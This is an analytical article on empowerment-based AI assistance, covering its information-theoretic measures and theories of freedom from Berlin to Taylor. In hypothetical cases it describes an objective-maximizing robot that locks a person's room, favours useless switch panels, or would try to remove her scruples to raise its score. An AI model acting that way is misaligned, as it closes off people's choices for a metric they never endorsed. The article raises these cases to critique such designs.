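# Freedom as capability and positive liberty as grounds for empowerment-based AI

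## What an empowering assistant maximizes, and why freedom is offered as its justification

An empowerment-based assistant is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that helps a person by increasing what the person can bring about, without trying to infer what the person wants. It may be a robot that clears a path, a program that suggests code, or a more general agent. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have pursued the idea since the second half of the 2010s. They have formalized it mathematically in several ways, and they often defend it in terms of autonomy, freedom, capability and power, which are also terms that moral and political philosophers use.

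Philosophers have long disagreed about what those words mean. Isaiah Berlin separated two concepts of liberty in a 1958 essay, and the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later based an account of well-being on what people are actually able to do and be. It is not obvious that any of them would accept a quantity of information as a measure of their ideal. Theories of freedom may support an assistant that gives people as many options as possible, or they may imply that only some options matter, and some of those more than others. The answer depends partly on what such an assistant maximizes, and the proposals differ on this more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

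### Helping without guessing

The better-known approach to assistance starts from the person's goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the machine has to infer it from the person's actions. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), points out that this inference can go wrong because the machine's model of how people act is mistaken, or because the true goal is not among those the machine considers. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by researchers at Berkeley and Princeton, adds that people may not know their own goals, or may change them. Programmers meet the problem daily. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes coding assistants whose suggestions begin well but go on to implement the wrong functions.

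Du and colleagues illustrate this problem with the example of a robot that controls four doors, A to D. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she is heading for B and opens B. If it had opened both B and C, she could have gone through C without the robot needing to know where she was going. Opening A and D as well would not have helped her further, because A is too small for her to fit through and D leads to the same place as C. The robot should therefore increase the number of different places she can reach rather than the number of open doors. She can reach two places whether it opens B and C or all four doors.

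There is another reason for the approach, which applies even when the robot knows the person's goal. Suppose heavy objects block a hallway that someone wants to walk down. A robot could move the objects or carry the person to the far end. The person gets there either way, but they do the walking themselves only if the robot moves the objects. Du and colleagues accept that either kind of help may be appropriate, depending on the situation, but their own method clears the path.

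The two reasons support different conclusions. If the only problem is that a machine doesn't know a person's goals, then empowerment is a second-best aim, which the machine should drop once it knows enough. Du and colleagues more or less accept this, since goal inference did better in their trials when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives empowerment the same fallback role: the less confident a system is in its estimate of someone's preferences, the more it should favour keeping that person's future options open. But if the problem is that help can turn a person into a bystander, knowing more about their goals won't solve it. This second worry is the main reason for appealing to freedom.

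### Three measures

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, in its technical sense, in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel. A person puts in an action, a later state of the world comes out, and the channel is a good one if an observer of the state could tell which action went in. In lightly simplified notation,

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

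Here s is the present state, A is the action (or sequence of actions) and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, or average uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is taken over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions, and information theorists call this maximum value the channel capacity.

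Suppose a person can bring about any one of k different outcomes for certain. Her action then determines the outcome, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero. H(S′ | s) is greatest when she chooses all the outcomes equally often, and it then equals log₂ k. A choice of two rooms gives 1 bit, four give 2 and eight give 3. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) gives the general rule that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different resulting states. A second room therefore adds as much empowerment for someone who has one as another hundred rooms add for someone who has a hundred.

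Taking the maximum over action probabilities also affects the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picked actions at random, the outcome would carry less than a tenth of a bit about the choice, since the odd action would rarely come up. The capacity is still a full bit, because the agent can produce two distinct effects. The agent never has to act with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. Empowerment, as the introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) explains, concerns only the effect an agent could have.

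An assistant at work among people has a practical difficulty with this, as it can observe only what they in fact do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore drops the maximum and uses the mutual information between a person's actual actions and later states, summed over time:

E_eff = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ).

This formula defines effective empowerment, where aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to influence further in the future. For a single choice between doors B and C, effective empowerment is 1 bit if the person uses each door half the time, and 0.47 bits if she uses C nine times in ten. If she always uses C, it is zero no matter what else is open, because someone who knew her habits would learn nothing from seeing where she ended up.

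Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with a hiker. At the top of a mountain, with many trails leading down, the hiker has a great deal of empowerment in the original sense, which they call potential empowerment. To have effective empowerment, the hiker must take different trails down on different occasions. They describe the contrast as one between "being in control" and "actively exerting control". This contrast matters for any appeal to freedom. A woman may go to the same church every Sunday when she could as easily go to a dozen others or to none. Her habit does not seem to make her unfree, yet her effective empowerment in this part of her life is zero.

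No goals appear in either formula, and Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham regard that as a defect. Power, they think, is at least in large part the ability to attain goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, accordingly begin with a set of possible goals, where a goal is simply a set of states in which things are as the person would like. For each goal g they define a number C_g between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of C_g one step later, or 0 if the story ends with the goal unmet. C_g is therefore the probability that the person would attain g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay: with γ = 0.9, a goal she is sure to reach in two steps has C_g = 0.81. Her goal-attainment power is

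I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of axioms, which also require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable attainment counts for more than chancy attainment.

With ζ = 2, two goals that a person can attain for sure give her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If she would attain each with probability 0.8, the squared probabilities sum to 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, and her power falls to 0.36 bits. Four goals at even odds give log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as a single sure goal. Heitzig and Potham motivate the choice of 2 with a person facing k outcomes that are equally likely whatever she does. Her power is then −log₂ k, the negative of the log₂ k she would have if she controlled the result completely. This symmetry is not evidence about how people weigh a sure thing against a gamble.

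The numbers C_g come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so adding options can reduce a person's power, which cannot happen under pure channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham consider a chooser who is more likely to pick the item she wants than any other item, but who makes mistakes more often as the menu grows. With her rationality parameter set to 2, a menu of six items gives her 1.09 bits of power and a menu of twenty gives her only 0.65, while her empowerment rises from 2.58 bits to 4.32.

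The measures compare as follows for the doors. The figures assume that the person picks one of the doors she can pass through, that the only goals are reaching the room behind B and reaching the room behind C, and that delay does not matter.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B is open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C are open; she uses each half the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
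| B and C are open; she always uses C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four are open; she uses B and C half the time each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C are open, but each jams one time in five; she tries each half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

In the third row, her goal-attainment power is 1 bit because she would go through B if she wanted the room behind it. Heitzig and Potham's robot is goal-agnostic, meaning it computes C_g for each hypothetical goal without forming a belief about which one is hers. But it needs a model of what she would do to pursue each one. If that model predicted that she would walk through C whatever she wanted, the figure would be zero here as well.

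*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the information in a person's actual behaviour can never exceed her empowerment, and that an assistant which maximizes empowerment may prefer to give her broad influence over things that serve none of her goals. Suppose the robot can either open doors B and C or hand the person a panel of ten switches, each of which works a small light she cares nothing about. Opening the doors is worth 1 bit of empowerment, while the panel is worth 10 because it can produce 1,024 patterns of light. Even in simulated environments that excluded such cases, empowerment, goal-attainment power and a third quantity that lies between them agreed on the best state only about half the time.

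Goal-attainment power avoids favoring the panel only if the individual patterns of light are not on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal, so a designer can still group all the patterns into one goal. But because they worry that someone may specify the list badly or manipulate it, they also offer a variant in which every state is its own goal, and that variant favors the panel again.

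### The vocabulary of freedom

An option is something a person can do or become if they choose to. A person's opportunity set is all the options open to them at one time, of which they will choose one. The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and Nussbaum developed, further distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is a state or activity that a person actually achieves, such as being nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings they can achieve.

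The word "real" is essential to the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen whom nobody would stop from voting, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. This citizen has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. A neighbour with a car has the capability, but doesn't achieve the functioning if they stay at home on election day.

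Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles to action, usually ones created by other people, while positive liberty is control over one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a smoker who drives across town on clear roads to buy cigarettes, and who will miss an appointment she cares about as a result. She has negative liberty because nobody is in her way, but she lacks positive liberty because she is in the grip of a craving she would rather not have. The entry also describes negative liberty as a matter of how many doors are open, and positive liberty as more about "going through the right doors for the right reasons". Some writers also use "positive liberty" to mean simply the ability to do something. A robot that opens door C for someone has certainly given her positive liberty in that sense, but it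 may not have put her in control of her life.

The three measures fit these terms only loosely. None of them distinguishes a door that a guard holds shut from one that was built too small, so none measures negative liberty as most of its defenders understand it. They also don't measure whether a person's aims are her own. Empowerment and goal-attainment power come closest to measuring the size of an opportunity set, or of a capability set if a capability need not be worth having. Effective empowerment instead measures how much difference a person's choices make, given the choices she is already inclined to make.

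### The argument from freedom

The researchers themselves write only briefly about freedom as a justification. Du and colleagues write that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state", and they look forward to assistants that help effectively while "guaranteeing as much human autonomy and control as possible". They leave the question of which kinds of autonomy matter, and to whom, to sociology, philosophy and psychology. Heitzig and Potham say more, holding that a "duty to empower others, especially those with little power" can rest on any of several moral theories. They cite Sen for the consequentialist defence and Nussbaum for the one based on virtue. They say the capability approach inspired their measure, which they describe as "directly based on the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals".

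None of this amounts to an argument, and it would be unfair to expect one from technical papers. But there does seem to be an argument in the background. What follows is a reconstruction, and nobody cited here has put it in this form:

1. To be free is to have options.
2. The more options a person has, the freer that person is.
3. Other things being equal, it is better for a person to be freer.
4. An assistant can add to a person's options without judging which options are worth having.

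Therefore an assistant can do a person good, by adding to that person's options, without judging what is worth having.

The argument is attractive because it makes the machine's ignorance of what people want almost an advantage and offers a way to help them without paternalism, that is, without overriding or steering their choices for their own good. The conclusion also appears to follow if "option" means the same thing throughout. An objection therefore has to challenge either a premise or the assumption that all the premises are true under a single meaning of "option".

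The example of Du and colleagues shows that Premise 2 has to be about distinct outcomes rather than open doors, so someone must decide which outcomes are distinct. If we look only at where the person ends up, door D adds nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute empowerment over whole paths, which makes the route through D different from the route through C and raises the hallway's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58. Neither count is a mistake, but choosing between them means taking a view on whether it matters to have two ways of getting to the same place, and the designer builds that view into the assistant.

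A more serious difficulty concerns premises 3 and 4 together. One reason to think more options are better is that they make a person more likely to get whatever she turns out to want. Some mathematical results support this. Ji and colleagues proved, for worlds with finitely many states, that the empowerment of a state guarantees a minimum ability to adapt to an unknown task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains a related guarantee linking effective empowerment to the person's average reward. Both results assume, roughly, that the person is no more likely to want one thing than another. Ji and colleagues also show that without this assumption, an empowered state may not help at all. But people are far more likely to want to leave a room than to want a particular pattern of ten lights, so treating these wants as equally likely is itself a false belief about what people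 want.

The other answer is that options are good whatever they are options for. This assumes nothing about what anyone wants, and it would make premise 4 safe. It also commits us to saying that the panel of lights adds more to the person's freedom than the open doors do, and that she is better off with it in that respect. A determined defender might accept this, but Du and colleagues seem unlikely to, since they recommend their method as a way to let people reach whichever goal they have.

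The appeal to Sen and Nussbaum does not settle whether an assistant can count capabilities without assessing them. Writers on capability disagree about whether the term covers only valuable doings and beings or also neutral and bad ones, such as the ability to pollute. If it covers all of them, an assistant could in principle do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term neutrally, but says this definition suits the approach only as a general framework, and that a theory with a particular purpose will probably have to select the capabilities that matter to it. An assistant has a particular purpose, so it will probably have to select them too. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares an empowering machine to a good parent, who equips a child to make consequential decisions and does not prescribe the best outcome. Good parents do leave a great deal open,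 but they also choose which abilities to foster, and they put reading well ahead of most others.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives every possible goal the same weight, but they note that one could replace the plain sum with an average that reflects the robot's changing beliefs about what a person actually wants. Depending on how fast those beliefs change, the result would lie somewhere between a purely empowering agent and an ordinary assistant. This would save the claim that options are useful, but it would give up premise 4 in its strict form, since the robot would count some options for more than others. It would weight them by what the person probably wants, which may differ from what she has reason to want.

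## From 1958: is being unable to do something a lack of freedom?

A robot that lifts someone over a step makes that person able to do more. Whether it also makes them freer depends on whether being unable to do something is a lack of freedom. The most influential modern answer, from *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958), originally a lecture at Oxford, is that it isn't. Berlin defined negative liberty as the size of the area in which people can do or be what they are able to do or be, without interference from others. Positive liberty concerns who or what controls whether someone does one thing rather than another, and Berlin warned that rulers could coerce people in its name.

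Under the negative concept of liberty, only other people can take away someone's liberty. A person who cannot jump ten feet in the air, read because she is blind, or understand the darker pages of Hegel is not coerced by that inability. Berlin wrote, "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom." Poverty was a harder case for him. If poverty were a kind of disease that stopped a man from buying bread as lameness stops him from running, we would not naturally call it a lack of freedom. Berlin thought people call it one only because they believe that other people have arranged things so that some have money and others do not, so calling poverty a lack of freedom depends on a theory about what causes it.

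Berlin was not entirely consistent about whether other people must intend to interfere. He says that coercion implies deliberate interference, but a few lines later he counts the part that others play in frustrating someone's wishes "with or without the intention of doing so". Much of the later dispute concerns this inconsistency.

### One formula for every freedom

MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, argued that there is only one concept here. Every intelligible claim about an agent's freedom, he held, has the form

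x is free from y to do (or become) z,

where x is an agent, y is a constraint or barrier, and z is an action or a condition of the agent. Speakers often leave a term out. "Smith is free to leave the country" sounds complete, but the speaker may mean only that no law forbids Smith to go. He may still lack the money for the passage, or have promised someone to stay. Until we know whether such things count as obstacles, we don't know what the speaker has told us.

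Every freedom is therefore both a freedom from something and a freedom to do something, so the popular way of distinguishing negative from positive liberty by the words "from" and "to" fails. The formula also changes the dispute about inability, because Berlin and someone who thinks that illness makes people unfree can mean the same thing by "freedom" and disagree about what can count as y.

MacCallum doubted that any simple rule about obstacles would sort writers into two camps. Under one such rule, only the presence of something can make a person unfree on the negative view, while on the positive view an absence can do so too. But we could say that an unguarded man in locked chains is unfree because of the presence of the chains or the absence of a key. MacCallum also gave a reason for not caring whether human beings created an obstacle. If we want to know how policies can relieve misery,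 what matters is whether human arrangements can remove the obstacle, and at what cost. He found this reasoning far from unreasonable, though he did not endorse it. Most engineers would probably think about an AI assistant this way.

MacCallum's formula caught on, and Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, counted the idea of a single overarching formula among the most widely accepted claims in the theory of liberty. Ian Carter, a political philosopher who works on the measurement of freedom, told Costella (2021) in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* that MacCallum's analysis allows for a spectrum of definitions, though the old labels survive as rough names for two families of theories.

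### Snowdrifts and locked doors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the theories using the example of a person who cannot leave the house. The person is equally unable to leave whether snow has blocked the door, someone else has locked it, or the person has locked it and destroyed the key.

Carter and Hillel Steiner hold that a person is unfree to do something only if other people's actions make it impossible, and that anyone who is not unfree is free. On their view, a woman trapped behind a snowdrift is free to leave although she can't. Ordinary speech allows this use of "free", though it sounds odd. Huseynli's doctoral thesis, *Bivalent Social Freedom* (2024), defends a view of this kind and gives the example of an athlete who says that she cannot run faster than Usain Bolt. Her coach may reply that she is free to do so, since nobody is preventing her.

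David Miller asks instead whether someone is morally responsible for the obstacle. Suppose a caretaker checks every room, finds nobody and locks the building, trapping a child hidden in a cupboard. For Carter and Steiner, the child is unfree because the caretaker caused the child's inability to leave. On a view like Miller's, we must first decide whether the caretaker is responsible for it, so people with different moral opinions may disagree about whether the child is unfree. The Stanford entry reports a recent proposal by Huseynli to reconcile the two views. If being responsible means only that others can ask you to answer for what you did, without implying blame, then the caretaker is responsible.

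People may also be responsible for what they fail to do. If a neighbour could easily clear the snow and doesn't, the woman may be unfree on Miller's view but not on Steiner's. Huseynli sides with Steiner because he thinks that if omissions count, almost every inability would be a lack of freedom. For example, perhaps somebody could visit Mars if governments had spent enough on space travel. If so, and if omissions count, governments have made us all unfree to go. Miller can reply that the neighbour had a duty to clear the snow, while no government has a duty to send us to Mars. But then we need a theory of duties before we can tell who is free.

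Matthew Kramer distinguishes three cases. A person is free to do what she is able to do, and unfree to do what she would be able to do if others did not prevent it. If only snow keeps her indoors, she is neither free nor unfree to leave. Other writers, including Amartya Sen, Philippe Van Parijs, Michael Garnett and, in some of his work, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, reject this middle category and hold that every inability is an unfreedom. In *Freedom as Non-Constraint* (2024), George Rainbolt also argues that natural constraints as well as human ones cause unfreedom.

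| Why she cannot leave | Carter, Steiner | Miller | Kramer | Cohen, Sen, Van Parijs, Garnett, Rainbolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately locks her in | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| A careful caretaker locks her in by accident | Unfree | Depends on whether the caretaker is responsible | Unfree | Unfree |
| Snow blocks the door and nobody could clear it | Free | Not unfree | Neither | Unfree |
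| Snow blocks the door and a neighbour could easily clear it | Free | Unfree if the neighbour is responsible | Neither | Unfree |
| She locked the door herself and destroyed the key | Free | Not unfree | Neither | Unfree |

### Cohen on the price of a ticket

Poverty looks at first like the snowdrift. Cohen (2001), in *Freedom and Money*, which he dedicated to Berlin's memory, argued that it is much more like the locked door. He set out the reasoning he opposed in steps:

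1. Interference by other people, or liability to it, reduces freedom, but lack of means does not.
2. To lack money is to lack means, and not to suffer interference.
3. Therefore poverty is not a lack of freedom.

Writers on the political right add that the primary task of government is to protect freedom, and conclude that relieving poverty is not part of that task. Berlin rejected this conclusion but accepted the three steps. Most critics on the left attack step 1 or the claim about government. Cohen instead attacked step 2.

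Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister in Glasgow but can't afford the fare. She is physically able to walk to the train and get on, but if she tries, the staff will stop her or put her off. Similarly, if she takes a sweater from a department store without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. If she paid, no one would interfere in either case. Cohen also imagines two travellers who try to board a plane. The state stops one because she has no passport, and the airline stops the other because she has no ticket. Since someone blocks both travellers, it is hard to see why only the one without a passport should count as unfree to board.

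This argument answers Berlin using his own idea of freedom. Berlin needed a theory about how people come to be poor before he would call poverty a lack of freedom. Cohen doesn't need one, because the conductor will stop the woman whether she lost her money through injustice, bad luck or gambling.

Cohen agrees that rich people are not free to take the sweater without paying either, but replies that they are free to take it by paying, while a poor person is not free to take it at all. A more serious objection is that the shop owns the sweater, so stopping the woman merely enforces a right and doesn't reduce her freedom. This objection builds a view about justice into the definition of freedom. As Carter explains in the interview with Costella, someone who defines freedom as the absence of violations of property rights can no longer defend private property on the ground that it is good for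 freedom.

Cohen's argument seems to succeed, but it leaves Berlin's distinction between inability and unfreedom intact. A lame man can't run, but no one like the conductor is there to stop him. If his inability is also a lack of freedom, it must be for a different reason.

### Bias and respect

In an addendum to the same paper, which Huseynli quotes, Cohen did argue that inability is enough for unfreedom, and he called the contrast between inability and unfreedom "a right-wing myth". Garnett worries that if natural limitations are not unfreedoms, political theorists may treat the limitations of physically disabled people as irrelevant. Van Parijs objects that the contrast draws attention away from what people are able to do and towards what they are allowed to do.

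Huseynli replies that we distinguish homicide from suicide and natural death, and somebody could abuse that distinction by claiming that the state should concern itself only with homicide. The right response would be to reject the claim about the state, not to call heart disease a kind of homicide in order to justify spending money on hospitals. Berlin's politics support this reply. Cohen reports that Berlin thought the obligation to promote health and education was no less stringent because it wasn't an obligation to promote liberty. The charge of bias is fair against people who add that protecting freedom is the main business of government, but it gives no reason to drop the distinction between inability and unfreedom.

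Huseynli adds that many of the things disabled people cannot do are unfreedoms even on the narrower view. A student in a wheelchair can't get to a lecture because an architect designed the stairs for people who walk. If the steps were 50 centimetres high instead of about 20, many elderly people and children could not climb them either, and we would easily see what the architect had done. But this argument is hard to reconcile with his refusal to count omissions. If the architect had left out the stairs, the student would still be on the ground floor. Arguably, she is stuck there because the architect failed to provide a lift or a ramp, which is an omission. Huseynli himself accepts that we can describe almost any conduct as either an action or an omission. If so, whether someone is unfree or merely unable may often depend on how we describe what somebody else did.

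A better reason for keeping the distinction is that being obstructed by others can matter to people even when they could not have acted anyway. The Stanford entry credits this idea to Peter Morriss, Intropi and a 2025 article by Huseynli, and calls it the "ability-independent" value of freedom. In an example from Huseynli's thesis, Matteo lives on a remote Pacific island and has destroyed his boat, so he can't get to Peru. The Peruvian government then builds a wall around the country and announces that it will let nobody in. Matteo can do exactly what he could do before, but he now seems to have a complaint against Peru, because it is obstructing him and part of respecting people is not obstructing them.

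Those who equate freedom with ability can answer that Matteo was insulted but lost no freedom. I don't see how the meaning of the word "freedom" could settle this, and perhaps it doesn't need settling, because both sides can agree that something happened to Matteo that a list of his abilities would not show. Another of Morriss's cases, which Huseynli also discusses, has the opposite lesson. A farmer passes a cave in which you are trapped. If the farmer ought to rescue you, it is because you can't get out, whether a rockfall or an enemy put you there. A rescuer can ignore the source of an obstacle, but someone who builds a wall can't, and an assistant may be in either position.

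### The jailer and the ramp

Morriss describes ability as a relation between two things, an agent and an action, whereas freedom has the three that MacCallum identified. Empowerment has the structure of an ability, since its formula contains a person's actions and the states that may result. An obstacle affects the calculation only by changing the probability of each result, and the formula does not include who put the obstacle there.

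Suppose a jailer is holding Ana inside a hut by keeping the door shut. Ben, who uses a wheelchair, is in another hut, and a landslip has left a ledge across his doorway that he can't get over. Each can be in only one place, so each has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. A robot can send the jailer away or lay a ramp over the ledge. Either job lets one person choose between hut and garden, which raises that person's empowerment to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Effective empowerment also rises from 0 to 1 if the person then uses each place half the time. So does goal-attainment power, if the only possible goals are being in the hut and being in the garden, and delay doesn't matter. If the robot has enough battery for only one job, none of the three measures gives it a reason to choose one person over the other.

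Cohen, Sen, Van Parijs, Garnett and Rainbolt can accept that the source of the obstacle doesn't affect how much freedom the robot provides, though they may still care what each person could do in the garden. Kramer would say that both Ana and Ben gain a freedom, but only Ana loses an unfreedom. Carter and Steiner would say that the robot frees Ana and makes Ben able to use a freedom he already had. Miller would ask whether anyone had a duty to clear the ledge. None of this implies that the robot should help Ana first, since Ben may need the garden more. Huseynli says explicitly that calling something an unfreedom does not make it more urgent than an inability.

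We also can't tell from the bits whether the jailer is a kidnapper or a prison officer. If freedom is defined without moral judgements, Ana is unfree in both cases. A reason to leave a lawful prisoner in prison would have to come from a theory of justice, and a designer would have to add it to the robot's objective.

The theories differ more sharply when one person faces both obstacles. Carla uses a wheelchair, and her hut has both a ledge and a jailer. Sending the jailer away adds 0 bits because she still can't get over the ledge, and laying a ramp adds 0 bits because the jailer is still there. A robot that looks only one step ahead has no reason to do either, whereas Steiner and Carter would say that she becomes free to leave as soon as the jailer goes. If there is no jailer and the robot itself locks Carla's door, perhaps to keep the heat in, she loses 0 bits as long as the ledge is there.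 A robot that plans further ahead would count a loss only if it expected someone to build a ramp. Carla's position is then much like Matteo's, and she might reasonably object.

The measures also don't capture the freedom people lose when someone withholds an assistant from them. Kramer imagines that Emily and Elmer are both unable to reach a rock at the top of a hill, until Elmer invents a tool for reaching it and refuses to let Emily use it. Her empowerment hasn't changed, but she could now reach the rock if Elmer did not prevent it, so the invention has made her unfree in a new respect. Kramer finds it counterintuitive that technical progress should reduce anyone's freedom. Huseynli thinks the result is correct, because another person is now responsible for one of the things Emily can't do. If capable assistants are expensive, or their owners keep them to themselves, many people will be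 in Emily's position.

Theorists who care about the source of constraints would therefore want to add to the objective, most obviously a ban on obstruction by the assistant itself. Suppose Dana can reach four rooms, giving her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. By locking one of them and using parts of its door to build ramps, a robot could give her access to five others. She would then have eight rooms and 3 bits, so a robot that maximizes empowerment would lock the room. Someone who equates freedom with ability and simply counts rooms will agree that Dana is freer. For Carter and Steiner, the robot has made her unfree to enter one room, and its ramps have not removed any unfreedom. Berlin thought it wrong to block every door but one before a man, "no matter how noble the prospect upon which it opens". Dana's robot leaves her far more than one door, but it too has taken a choice from her for the sake of something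 its objective scores higher.

The ban does not follow from a definition of unfreedom alone, because someone who wanted to minimize unfreedom might let the robot lock one door if that would persuade five jailers to leave. The ban also needs the premise that Dana can expect the robot, and the people who run it, not to obstruct her, whatever they do for her elsewhere. A designer could implement this by letting the robot maximize bits only among plans in which it closes no option that was open to her.

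Such a rule would need exceptions, since a robot may have to stop one person from hurting another. Dana might also ask the robot to lock the room where she keeps her cigarettes. She then can't get in, and Carter and Steiner would have to call her unfree to enter as long as the robot keeps the door shut. But a ban based on respect for Dana can hardly forbid the robot to do what she asked.

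## From 1979: freedom as open options and freedom as governing oneself

Dana's robot locked up her cigarettes because she asked it to. She now has fewer options, but she may be more in charge of her life. The philosopher Charles Taylor, who had studied under Berlin, argued in a 1979 essay (reprinted in 1985 as *What's wrong with negative liberty*) that a theory of freedom has to allow for cases like this.

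Taylor distinguished opportunity concepts of freedom from exercise concepts. On an opportunity concept, freedom depends on what options a person has, whether or not she uses them. On an exercise concept, freedom consists in actually directing one's life, so someone who drifts is less free than she could be, however many options she has. Positive theories need an exercise concept, while negative theories can use either. A liberal such as John Stuart Mill, for example, opposes interference partly so that people can develop in their own way, and developing is something they have to do. Taylor's target was the view that freedom is only the absence of external obstacles, so Doyle (2020), in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, goes too far in describing him as denouncing all concepts of negative liberty. Taylor thought liberals fell back on that view because it looked like the safest defence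 against totalitarianism, and he complained that critics of positive liberty generally have an extreme left-wing theory in mind.

In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) draws on Taylor's distinction for a framework to guide AI policy, but pairs freedom as opportunity with "freedom as capability". Since a capability in Sen's sense is itself an opportunity, the pairing can hide that distinction. Empowerment is an opportunity concept in Taylor's sense, and goal-attainment power mostly is too. Effective empowerment looks more like an exercise concept because it depends on what people do. But it measures only the difference their choices make, which can be large even when they are being manipulated.

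### Traffic lights and churches

Taylor's best-known argument compares Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion. Few Londoners worship in public, and most of them only weekly, but nearly all Londoners stop at traffic lights every day. Albania presumably had far fewer lights per head. Britain may well prevent a larger number of acts than Albania did, yet nobody concludes that Albania was the freer country. Taylor thinks this is because worship is central to many people's lives in a way that crossing a junction thirty seconds sooner is not. To judge how free people are, we therefore have to rank the purposes that obstacles frustrate.

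He then turns to obstacles inside the person. People rank their desires, seeing some as worthier or more truly their own than others. Someone may badly want a career that involves public speaking but be held back by an irrational fear of it. Someone else may keep wrecking a marriage he values with spiteful remarks. Each may experience the fear or the spite as a fetter, and would lose nothing he cares about if it went away. If we already judge restrictions on freedom by how much they matter to a person's purposes, it seems arbitrary to count the locked church as a restriction but not the fear or the spite.

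Taylor's last step, the controversial one, is to argue that people can be wrong about what their own internal obstacles are. A defender of negative liberty might admit that such obstacles exist but insist that each person is the final judge of hers. Taylor replies that spite, for example, may rest on a false belief that the other person deserves it, and a spiteful person may not see it as an obstacle. He also mentions the murderer Charles Manson and the terrorist Andreas Baader, who had a strong sense of purpose that was full of confusion. If a person can be mistaken about which purposes matter, she can also be mistaken about how free she is.

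Some of these steps are more secure than others. The comparison with Albania shows that options need weights, but a weighted list of options is still an opportunity concept. A designer could give church a thousand times the weight of a green light without asking whether the person is in control of herself. Weighting would also stop an empowerment-maximizing robot from choosing the panel of ten small lights over two open doors. Only the cases of fear and spite put the person's own judgement in doubt and suggest that something besides the list matters.

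Eric Nelson (2005), in *Liberty: One Concept Too Many?*, replied to attempts to keep positive liberty as a separate concept. He argued that the writers usually placed in the positive camp also think of freedom as the absence of constraints. They differ only in counting more things as constraints, including passions, ignorance and false beliefs. On this reading, the man held back by fear fits MacCallum's formula because he is unfree in that his own fear prevents him from speaking.

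Nelson seems right about these cases, though less obviously right about someone who has no particular fear and never gets round to deciding anything. But his reply does not remove the practical difficulty. Goal-attainment power, for example, uses a prediction of how a person would behave if she had a given goal. If stage fright would keep her from the lectern, it lowers her score for the goal of giving a speech, just as a locked hall would. A scruple against reading out someone else's letters also lowers her score for the goal of reading them out. We would call the fear a constraint and the scruple part of who she is, but the formula treats them the same way, so a robot aiming to raise her score might try to remove both.

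### From self-mastery to coercion

Berlin had warned in 1958 about where talk of inner obstacles can lead. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A person wants to be her own master, so that her life depends on her own decisions.
2. She can be a slave to her passions as well as to other people. There is therefore a self that ought to rule and a self that ought to obey.
3. The self that ought to rule is her real self. It is rational and wants what is good for her in the long run, whatever she happens to feel now.
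4. Other people may know better than she does what her real self wants. In some versions the real self is not even hers alone, and belongs to a church, a class or a state.
5. If they force her to do what her real self wants, they are carrying out her own will. They have not coerced her, and she is freer than before.

Someone who has reached the last step can "bully, oppress, torture" people in the name of their own freedom. The paradox of positive liberty is that an ideal of being one's own master ends up justifying obedience to someone else. Berlin thought this was a historical tendency, not a logical consequence. He admitted that negative liberty could be misused in the same way, by saying that only the real self must be left alone, but he thought self-mastery had historically been easier to misuse.

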